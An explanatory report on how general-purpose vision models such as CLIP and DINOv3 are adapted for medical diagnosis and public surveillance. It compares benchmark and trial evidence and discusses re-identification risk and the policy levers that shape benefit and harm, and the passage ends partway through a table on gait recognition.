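# General-purpose vision models in medical diagnosis and public surveillance: how policy decides the balance of benefit and harm

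## What a general-purpose vision model is, and who decides how it is used

A general-purpose vision model is an AI system that converts images into numbers that can be used for many tasks. A company or university trains it once on a huge, varied set of images, before anyone has chosen a particular use. Other developers then adapt it to their own tasks with far less data and computing power than they would need to start from nothing. Medical researchers have applied such models to chest X-rays and brain scans, which could lead to earlier or cheaper diagnosis. Biometrics researchers have applied them to faces and irises, which could help police find a wanted person in a crowd but could also let a state or a company follow people through public places without their knowledge.

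Since one model can serve all these purposes, its effect depends heavily on rules about who may download it, what evidence a diagnostic product needs before doctors use it, and when police may scan a street. Three models come up repeatedly in research on both diagnosis and surveillance: CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Meta released in 2023 and August 2025.

### Pretraining

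Pretraining means training a model on a large, general collection of images before anyone picks a use for it. The most important part of the model here is the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters (also known as weights), the internal numbers that determine which embedding it produces for each image. After good training, similar images have similar embeddings. CLIP and the DINO models differ in what determines which images count as similar.

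To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. At each step, the program compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, about a billion combinations, and adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the mismatched ones lower. The score is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. After training, a photograph of a dog has an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog".

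The DINO models learn from images alone, without captions or labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) explain in *DINOv2* that a caption only approximates what is in a picture, so a model that learns from captions may miss what the caption leaves out. Their method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The program takes several crops from one picture, passes different crops through the two copies, and adjusts the student to make its output match the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier ones. In a second exercise, the program hides small patches of the picture from the student, which has to reproduce the teacher's output for the missing parts. This training encourages features that stay stable when the view of an object changes, and that stability matters for identification.

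DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters. Its makers built a training set of 142 million images by searching 1.2 billion web pictures for ones that resembled existing curated collections. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts, selected 1.689 billion for balanced coverage, and trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters, which Meta rounds to 7 billion. Earlier attempts at this size had been limited because, in long training runs, the features for individual patches of an image got worse while the features for the whole image improved. The team fixed this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the model whose patch features were cleaner. Developers need patch features to outline a lesion or locate a person in a video frame.

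Few users run the full model. Meta also released smaller versions trained to imitate it, and these are still in use. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, used four of them, with 86 to 307 million parameters, as its strong general-purpose baseline.

### From an image to an answer

Adaptation turns this general encoder into a working tool. A brain scan, for example, has one grey channel, but the encoder takes the three channels of a colour photograph, so the developer copies the grey channel into all three, as *DINO-MVR* (2026) does for MRI, CT and ultrasound. The encoder divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, processes them together and outputs the embedding, which is 768 numbers in a mid-sized DINOv3 and 4,096 in the largest.

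The cheapest thing to do next is to leave the encoder's weights fixed, or "frozen", and train a small classifier on the embeddings. The simplest classifier is one line of algebra:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. The developer fits w and b using labelled examples. With 768 numbers in the embedding, the developer has 769 values to fit, compared with billions in pretraining.

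A developer can go further and adjust the encoder lightly, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small added component along with the classifier. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) applied LoRA to 30 pretrained models to detect people who try to fool a face recognition system with a fake or blended face. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and takes more computation.

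Quicker ways of adapting a model can perform worse, at least for chest X-rays. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods across seven collections totalling 816,183 X-rays. Frozen features from the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 did worse than fully fine-tuned models of 86 to 89 million parameters. Evidence that anyone can adapt a model in an afternoon therefore doesn't show that it will perform well enough for a clinic.

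CLIP can also classify images without any further training. The user writes the possible answers as text, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each answer into an embedding, and the program picks the one closest to the embedding of the image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of everyday things, this method chose the right category 76.2% of the time without using any of the test's 1.28 million training examples. Radford and colleagues found it quite weak at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. DINOv3 can work this way too, but only after an extra training stage that aligns it with text.

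### Why the embedding does not settle the use

An embedding has no label, so what it reveals depends on the information the user stores with it. If a hospital stores embeddings of scans with diagnoses, a new scan whose embedding is close to those of the pneumonia cases probably shows pneumonia. If someone stores the embeddings with names instead, the same comparison can identify the patient, since a new scan whose embedding is close to that of Mrs Jansen's old scan is probably hers.

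Researchers have used the same chest X-rays both to detect disease and to recognize patients. ChestX-ray14 is a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used it to test the detection of 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and the best DINOv3 version averaged an AUC of 0.823. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network on the same set to tell whether two X-rays show the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. The two tasks are not really comparable, and the disease labels contain errors because software extracted them from written reports. Still, a chest X-ray seems to be at least as good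 a record of who someone is as of what is wrong with them.

Packhäuser and colleagues trained their network for identification. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested whether general encoders retain identity without being trained to do so. They used two collections of brain scans in which each person had several scans taken at different times. One of the encoders was the original DINO, DINOv2's forerunner, which was trained on everyday photographs and no medical images. For each scan, they found the closest match to its embedding among all the others. With DINO, the closest match belonged to the same patient 82% of the time in one collection (150 people) and 97% in the other (69 people), where guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*,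 also report re-identification from scans of the retina.

In the brain scan study, fifteen ordinary anatomical measurements did about as well as the encoder, at 75% and 99.9%. The identifying information comes from the brain itself, and the encoder merely fails to remove it. Bajar and colleagues also mention a dispute over an earlier study of this kind, whose critics attributed its matches to near-identical images. The matches in the Bajar study span separate visits, which answers part of that objection but leaves open how much the scanner or clinic contributed.

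In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 general-purpose models on faces and irises without adapting them. On a well-known set of face photographs, they reached a true match rate of 96.77% at a false match rate of 1%, well short of purpose-built face recognition. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) likewise reports that untuned CLIP and DINOv2 perform well above chance but below dedicated networks, especially on difficult images.

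### Dual use and marginal contribution

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Radford and colleagues prefer the term "omni-use" for some of CLIP's abilities. They give the example of software that reads text in images, which can make old documents searchable, help blind people use a computer, or record licence plates. They also raised surveillance as a risk in the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP.

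A general-purpose model's marginal contribution is what it adds to a use beyond what existing tools already make possible. Knowing this is more useful to a decision-maker than knowing that the model can be used for harm, which is also true of a camera. The idea comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines the marginal risk of an openly released model as the extra misuse it allows compared with closed models or older technology. The same comparison applies to benefit. If a hospital's present software finds the same tumours as a new encoder, then even if the encoder scores well, its marginal benefit there is zero.

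*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the procedure that Kapoor and colleagues propose. The assessor specifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The assessor next provides evidence of how much risk release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and finally states any assumptions and uncertainties. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, and a comparison on release day is not enough because later fine-tuning can change what a model does.

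Face recognition shows why the baseline matters. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, reports that general-purpose models help when a developer has few face images, but that their advantage shrinks with large face datasets. Such datasets are not hard to get, whereas expert-labelled medical images often are, so general-purpose models should presumably add more to medicine than to ordinary face recognition. We can infer little from this about rarer kinds of surveillance for which no good dataset exists.

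The measure itself also has a weakness. If ten developers release similar models one after another, each can truthfully show that its own release added almost nothing, even though the ten together may have added a lot. A regulator who looks at releases one at a time will miss this combined effect.

### Counting the errors

Diagnostic tools and watchlist cameras both raise alerts, so the same few measures apply to both. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, such as how many it flags out of 100 people with the disease or 100 passers-by who are on the watchlist. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Whoever sets the alert threshold chooses the balance between the two, since a lower threshold flags more true cases but also more non-cases.

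Neither measure tells a doctor or a police officer how far to trust an alert. For that they need the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of true cases among all the people the system examines:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If a system has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, 91% of its alerts are correct in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease. That share falls to 31% in a medical screening programme where five people in 1,000 are ill, and to just under 1% in a crowd where one person in 10,000 is on the watchlist. A false alert in screening usually leads to another test, but in the street it may lead to a police stop.

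The 1% false match rate for face recognition in the study by Sony and colleagues is easy to misread, because it applies to a single comparison between two pictures. A camera that checks each passer-by against a watchlist of 1,000 faces makes 1,000 comparisons per person, so at that setting it would produce about ten false matches for each passer-by. A usable system needs a far stricter threshold, so the relevant figure is its sensitivity at that threshold.

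### Who holds which lever

Between the pretraining run and the patient or passer-by there is a chain of separate decisions, and different organisations make them.

| Who | What they decide | Levers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI, Meta) | Training images; whether and how to release the weights | Filtering data, staged or closed release, licence terms | Cannot recall copies |
| Host of the weights | Who can download or run the model on its site | Access checks, removal, some monitoring | Users can pass copies on |
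| Company that adapts the model | The task, the labels, the customers | Testing, product design, the declared intended use, refusal to sell | Competitors may sell instead |
| Hospital or police force | Whether to deploy, the threshold, the watchlist, who checks alerts | Procurement, local trials, staff rules, switching it off | Often depends on the seller's figures |
| Regulator | Which uses need approval, and on what evidence | Approval, conditions, bans, inspection, fines | Sees mainly the uses that someone declares |
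| Court | Whether a particular use was lawful | Orders to stop, damages, limits on evidence | Usually acts after the event |

The developer makes the first decisions and has the most options, but some of these options are less effective than they appear. Oquab and colleagues blurred identifiable faces in the web pictures they gathered for DINOv2, but the finished model still recognises faces well above chance. They did not blur the curated collections they added, so this is not a clean test of the method. It does suggest that a developer cannot assume a model lacks a capability just because it tried to exclude the relevant training data.

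Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer and the host can stop new downloads but can do nothing about existing copies. A licence can ban certain uses, but the ban is hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. By default, the developer does not see what people do with the model. This benefits a hospital, which can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to an outside company. It also lets a police force or a stalker run the model locally without the developer seeing how they use it.

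Control over an open model therefore passes to the people who adapt and deploy it, and to those who regulate them. Some of their decisions will look like technicalities, such as whether a hospital may share embeddings instead of scans to protect its patients' privacy. One criterion in the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines on anonymisation is whether someone could link records that belong to the same person. Bajar and colleagues found that this was possible for several of the encoders they tested, and they suggest that hospitals run the linkage test on an encoder before they share anything it produces.

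## Testing what the model adds to medical diagnosis

Researchers can judge the health benefit of a general-purpose vision model in three steps, each slower and more expensive than the one before. First, they adapt the model to a medical task and score it on images whose correct answers they know. Next, they give the same test to models pretrained on medical images, because a hospital could use one of those instead. Finally, they introduce a finished tool for some patients but not others and compare the two groups' outcomes.

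Researchers have tested DINOv3 on many benchmarks and increasingly compare it with medical models. There is much less evidence of how image-reading tools affect patients. Some of the best comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, but the tool in that trial reads only breast images.

### DINOv3 on medical benchmarks

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv3 on public collections of X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans, ultrasound, endoscopy images, tissue slides and electron microscope images. The tasks were classification (such as deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia), segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) and registration (aligning two images of the same organ). The team kept the encoder frozen, so the scores mostly reflect what DINOv3 had learned from Instagram photographs. DINOv3 takes flat pictures, so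 the team encoded each slice of a CT or MRI scan separately and then combined the results.

The table compares the best DINOv3 score on each of nine of these tasks with the best rival score in the same study. Dice measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match.

| Task | Images | Measure | Best DINOv3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 112,120 X-rays | AUC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
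| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 29,700 X-rays | AUC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| 18 abnormalities on CT | 47,000 scans | AUC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Aligning heart MRI scans | 150 patients | Dice | 75.9 | 75.7 (Anatomix) |
| Outlining organs and tumours on CT and MRI | 10 collections | Dice | about 74 | 81.4 (nnU-Net) |
| Sorting gut images from a swallowed camera | 47,238 frames | Accuracy | 77.7% | 99.3% (VAPCaps) |
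| Breast cancer spread in lymph node slides | 399 slides | AUC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Outlining tumours on whole-body PET/CT | 1,014 scans | Dice | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |
| Tracing neurons in electron microscope images | 125 slices | Error (lower is better) | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |

(The paper prints an average of 71.3 for DINOv3 on the ten outlining collections, but the individual scores it lists average about 74.)

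On chest X-rays, DINOv3 roughly matches BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million images and captions in medical research articles. That is a good result for a model that has never trained on a medical image. DINOv3's lead over CT-CLIP on CT scans is less impressive than it looks, because CT-CLIP had only about 50,000 training samples.

On tissue slides, DINOv3 did no better than ResNet50, a much older network whose AUC was 0.842. DINOv3's training set has about a thousand times as many photographs as ImageNet, which ResNet50 was trained on, but the extra pretraining gave it no advantage here. Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned to recognise shapes and structures from photographs, whereas pathologists look for fine texture and the appearance of single cells.

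PET scans are even less like photographs, because they show how actively tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. On whole-body scans, the best-scoring version of DINOv3 found about half of the tumour area, but over 90% of what it outlined was not tumour. The failure on electron microscope images matters more to neuroscientists than to patients, because those images show the brains of flies and mice.

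Larger versions of DINOv3 were not reliably better. The largest did best on the 14 chest X-ray findings, but beat the smallest by less than 0.01. The middle size did best on CT, and the smallest beat it by 0.035 on lymph node slides. The exception was neuron tracing, where the largest made about half as many errors as the smallest. A hospital or regulator can't use a model's size, or its scores on everyday photographs, to infer how well it will read scans.

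Liu and colleagues tested only frozen encoders, which probably understates what a developer could achieve. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got 0.823 on the same chest X-rays, with a nearly identical list of findings, by using full fine-tuning. Image resolution also mattered. At 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. At 512 by 512, it gave the best result in all six collections of adult X-rays, mainly because it was better at detecting small spots and findings with fine edges, but the direct gain over DINOv2 was at most 0.018. Going up to 1,024 pixels produced a significant improvement in only 2 of 15 comparisons and made training several times slower.

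These results apply to the DINO family and may not carry over to other general-purpose models. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) contrasts DINOv2 with the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on a billion outlines drawn on 11 million images. A model trained on outlines needs a different amount of adaptation from one trained without them.

### Comparison with medically trained models

UNI, which performed best on lymph node slides, is an encoder trained with the DINOv2 method on images of tissue. It is also larger than the DINOv3 versions in that test, so the training images may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a pathology laboratory that can obtain UNI gains nothing from DINOv3 on this task.

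The laboratory does benefit from Meta's decision to publish the DINOv2 training method. Microsoft's RAD-DINO applies the method to chest X-rays, and *M3-Score* (2026) describes RadioDINO, a family of encoders trained the same way on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. A general-purpose project can therefore help medicine even where no doctor uses its weights, so a policy on releasing weights affects only part of the benefit.

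In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for brain scans, NeuroVFM, on 566,915 CT and MRI examinations from Michigan Medicine, a US hospital group. They hid most of each three-dimensional scan and trained the network to predict the embedding of the hidden part from the rest. They then tested it on all patients who had a CT or MRI scan of the head or neck during the following year, more than 50,000 examinations in all. To compare NeuroVFM with several rivals, they trained identical classifiers for 156 diagnoses on each model's frozen embeddings.

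NeuroVFM averaged an AUC of 0.927 on CT and 0.925 on MRI. DINOv3, which was trained on photographs, scored 0.022 lower, at about 0.90. The difference is real, but DINOv3 performed nearly as well.

Comparing NeuroVFM with its rival NeuroMAE helps separate the effect of the training method from that of the hospital data. NeuroMAE learned from the same Michigan scans by reconstructing hidden parts of the image itself, and it trailed NeuroVFM by 0.016. It therefore beat DINOv3 by only about 0.007, so most of NeuroVFM's lead over DINOv3 seems to come from its training method. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) supports this interpretation, since its model, Neuro-JEPA, outperformed NeuroVFM after training on less than a third as many scans.

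The comparison may not have shown DINOv3 at its best. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, a preprint by Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025), used a mid-sized version and shrank each slice to 224 by 224 pixels, the resolution at which DINOv3 had no consistent advantage on X-rays. Most of the brain scans were only about that wide already, so the shrinking may have made little difference. Full fine-tuning might have closed more of the gap. The preprint also reports that a full training run of NeuroVFM takes under 1,000 GPU-hours, which many universities can afford, but half a million examinations are much harder to obtain.

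Medical pretraining does not guarantee better results. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* compared seven encoders on 8,842 X-rays, mainly for checking the position of tubes. Embeddings from Google's CXR Foundation and Microsoft's MedImageInsight separated the categories most clearly, and developers could train the classifiers on an ordinary processor. CXR Foundation is part of Health AI Developer Foundations, Google's collection of medical models that developers can download and adapt. Kondepudi and colleagues could not get clinically usable findings on brain scans from MedGemma, a model in the same collection that generates text. *M3-Score* also describes a study of artificially generated scans in which encoders trained on radiology images gave inconsistent rankings of the generators, which often differed from experts' judgments.

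General-purpose assistants that accept images have the same weakness as DINOv3, because few hospital scans are public. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained Neuro-VL on nearly a million brain examinations and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. Neuro-VL's accuracy was 15.9 percentage points higher on average across 17 groups of questions. Replacing the right diagnosis in the question with a wrong one reduced GPT-5.4's success rate from 99.6% to 44.5%, but Neuro-VL's only from 95.1% to 90.2%. This difference could matter more than the average score in a clinic, where the referring doctor often already has a diagnosis in mind. The same team built Neuro-VL and the benchmark, although the benchmark includes 24 public datasets from outside the team's hospitals.

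General-purpose encoders should therefore add most where nobody has yet trained a good medical one. Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, reviewed 67 studies of models trained on radiology images. Of the 34 that covered a single part of the body, 21 were on the brain and one each was on the heart, thyroid and breast. Another 30 studies covered several body parts, so these organs are not wholly neglected, but a developer working on the thyroid has far fewer medical models to choose from than one working on the brain.

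### The saving in labelled data

Pretraining can also reduce the number of labelled examples a hospital needs, which helps with rare diseases, where there may be only a few dozen cases to label.

In 2023, Google researchers introduced REMEDIS, which combined pretraining on everyday photographs with further pretraining on unlabelled medical images. At a new site, a REMEDIS model needed between 1% and 33% of the site's labelled images to match a conventionally trained model that used all of them. The conventional model reflected standard practice at the time, so the result gives no reason to expect a similar saving in labelled images from replacing one modern encoder with another.

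The brain scan study gives a more recent indication of how much is left to gain. To match its rivals' performance, NeuroVFM needed 31.5% to 55.9% fewer labelled positive cases on CT and 6.5% to 37.9% fewer on MRI. That is at most a 2.3-fold reduction, but it could still make a tool for a rare condition feasible.

### What happened to patients

In a silent trial, a model runs on new scans without its output guiding treatment. Such a trial can safely reveal what the model misses, but it can't show whether patients would have fared better with it. In January 2026, Kondepudi and colleagues ran a week-long silent trial of NeuroVFM, paired with a language model, on head and neck scans across the Michigan system. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) reports that the NeuroVFM system sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, against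 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5. The NeuroVFM system missed critical findings in 21 of the 155 patients who had them, or 14%. Its overall accuracy was high partly because many patients had nothing urgent to find.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

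The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. This rate reflects real harm more closely than a score on stored images does.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
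| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. That is a benefit in itself where screening programmes are short of radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* says many are.

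If 800 of every 100,000 women screened have a cancer that screening could find, screening with two radiologists would find 73.8% of them, or 590, and screening with AI support would find 80.5%, or 644. That is 54 more cancers found at screening, about one for every 1,850 women screened.

This example assumes that each extra cancer found at screening is one fewer missed, but the trial's figures don't fit that assumption well. According to the position paper, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 140 per 100,000. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 21 per 100,000. If we take both figures at face value, about 120 of the extra 140 cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of them would probably have been found at a later round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never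 have caused harm.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, and it can lead to needless surgery or radiotherapy. The expert panel thinks it is not the main explanation for the extra cancers, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial offers some support for this view, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue. But a small tumour that has not spread could be either a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should remain to be found in the same women next time.

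The size of the gain also changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

### What the trial says about general-purpose models

Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used Transpara 1.7.0 from ScreenPoint Medical. The company built Transpara for breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, an older design than the transformers in most versions of DINOv3.

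The trial is good evidence that image-reading AI can improve screening when radiologists use it in a well-organised programme. Other developers could follow its design, which used random assignment, a whole screening population and an outcome that takes two years to measure. The trial did not test a product built on DINOv3, so it isn't evidence that one would do as well. It may even make it harder to establish what a general-purpose model adds in mammography, since any new product now has to beat a specialised tool that already works.

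General-purpose models may have little room to improve on existing mammogram-reading software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5%, against 45.0% before). Several other systems had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian data, and the researchers suggest that software reading alone may have reached a plateau. If they are right, a better encoder would help less than a better way of combining software and radiologists.

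The trial's result does not automatically extend even to the next version of Transpara. Replacing the whole encoder with a general-purpose one would be a much larger change and would require new evidence.

### How the benefit gets lost

A tool that works at one hospital can fail at another, where the scanners, tissue stains and patients differ. Liu and colleagues measured this with the lymph node slides. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on 324 slides from hospitals that had not contributed to it. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 76.1% with the smallest DINOv3, but only from 95.1% to 93.7% with UNI.

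The errors also changed, with fewer missed cancers but a larger share of false alarms. At the original hospitals, DINOv3 caught 68% of the slides with cancer, and 90% of its alerts were correct. At the new hospitals, it caught 89%, but only 59% of its alerts were correct. The classifier flagged far more slides, which suggests its alert threshold no longer suited the images. A hospital can correct a bad threshold if it has local cases to check against. If it installs the tool with the default settings, it may not notice the problem until its pathologists are overwhelmed by false alarms.

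Google's mammography system had similar results in Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower. Both percentages are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the study followed women for 39 months and so counted cancers that appeared much later. The researchers then ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones.

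A model can also score well at the hospital that supplied its training scans and much worse elsewhere. HLIP, an encoder that learned from the Michigan scans and their written reports, was 0.010 behind NeuroVFM on the hospital's own diagnoses. Kondepudi and colleagues then trained classifiers for Alzheimer's disease on one public collection and applied them unchanged to two others. NeuroVFM's AUCs were 0.935 and 0.881, and HLIP's were 0.762 and 0.691. Part of that gap may arise because HLIP learned from radiology reports, which seldom say outright that a patient has Alzheimer's. Vergara-Richart and colleagues, who work for the imaging company Quibim, found that the studies they reviewed did not consistently report tests across hospitals and scanners. Without such tests, buyers have little idea how a model will perform on their own patients.

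Average scores can also hide worse results for particular groups of patients, most clearly children in these studies. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant benefit from DINOv3 on children's chest X-rays, even at the resolution that helped with adults. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered 61.8% of questions about children's brain scans correctly, against 89.2% for Neuro-VL. This 27-point gap is much wider than the average gap between the two models. The children's X-ray collection had only 9,125 images and three labels, so the small dataset could explain the X-ray result as much as the patients' age. Even so, testing a tool only on adults does not justify selling it to a children's hospital.

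Evidence on other groups is more reassuring. The British study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, and NeuroVFM performed well across them. In the Swedish trial, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. These results may not apply to a different product, since two tools with the same average performance can make errors on different people.

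The most common disappointment is probably that a tool is less accurate when doctors use it than it was on stored images. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In studies where radiologists read a set of test cases, AI outperformed them, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. In studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive women in real screening programmes, the two were about equal. Presumably radiologists do better in their normal work, where they have earlier images and colleagues to consult.

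Transpara shows that even a useful tool can help much less in practice than its test results suggest. On the Norwegian mammograms, version 1.7 gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed and which appeared later. In the Swedish trial, using Transpara reduced interval cancers by 12%, and possibly not at all. The two countries' programmes differ, but the gap also arose because a top score in the trial only sent the mammogram to a second radiologist, and the radiologists still had to see something worth investigating.

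## Testing what the same model adds to surveillance

Police can already buy face recognition software trained on millions of faces, and anyone can download programs that detect and track people in video. CLIP or DINOv2 contributes to surveillance only what it adds to these tools. It seems to add very little when a camera has a clear view of a face. It adds more when the face is distant or hidden, and it can also let people search for things that no existing software was trained to find.

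### OpenAI's tests of CLIP

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on surveillance footage. They took 515 images from 12 outdoor video sequences, mostly of places like car parks and campuses, and wrote at least six possible captions for each. Without any training on this footage, CLIP picked the right caption 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption 40.7% of the time. On small details, such as whether a person was standing in the corner, it did little better than guessing.

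Radford and colleagues also gave CLIP photographs of celebrities and lists of names. It chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. CLIP had learned these names only from the text that accompanied pictures on the web. The scores were well below those of commercial software for recognising celebrities, and most people have far fewer captioned pictures online than celebrities. But the researchers expected more powerful models to need fewer and fewer pictures to connect a face with a name.

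"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" concluded that CLIP had little appeal for popular surveillance tasks like face recognition, because large datasets and good specialised models already existed. CLIP also wasn't designed to locate or outline objects in a picture. The paper considered it more important for "bespoke, niche surveillance use cases" that had no suitable dataset, where it could also reduce the skill needed to build a tool.

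OpenAI was assessing its own product, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. Later tests by other researchers support its conclusion about faces. It holds less well for gait recognition, where developers have turned to general-purpose encoders even though datasets exist.

### Faces

Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, tested several versions of CLIP on 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. For each photograph, they found the other photograph with the closest embedding. With the best version of CLIP, the two photographs showed the same person 80.95% of the time. A free Python package for face recognition was right 87.61% of the time. Accuracy rose with the size of the CLIP model up to a point, then fell.

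CLIP can therefore recognise faces without adaptation, and Sony and colleagues found the same for other general-purpose models. But a better face recognition tool is available free, so this ability adds almost nothing to what a police force or a stalker could already do.

The best specialised systems are far ahead of both. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* cites a test by NIST, the US standards agency, that compared photographs taken at the border with a database of 12.4 million visa photographs. The leading system missed only 0.13% of the people who were in the database. A general-purpose encoder gives developers a head start when they have few images, but this matters little here because they have had access to sets of millions of faces for years.

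These visa and border photographs are much clearer than most street footage. Specialised face recognition becomes much less accurate when the face is blurred, turned away or only a few pixels wide, so other ways of recognising someone could help more in those cases.

### Gait

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. It works at a distance, without their cooperation, and when they have covered their faces. Most older systems first reduce a video to silhouettes or stick figures. BigGait, introduced in 2024, uses features from DINOv2 instead, and its successor, BiggerGait, can use several encoders.

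In *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped only the encoders in these two systems. The table gives the percentage of walking videos whose closest match in the database showed the same person. SigLIP2 is a newer model that, like CLIP, learned from images and text.

| System | Encoder | People who changed clothes (CCPG) | Outdoor walks (SUSTech1K) | Many camera angles and conditions (CCGR-MINI) |
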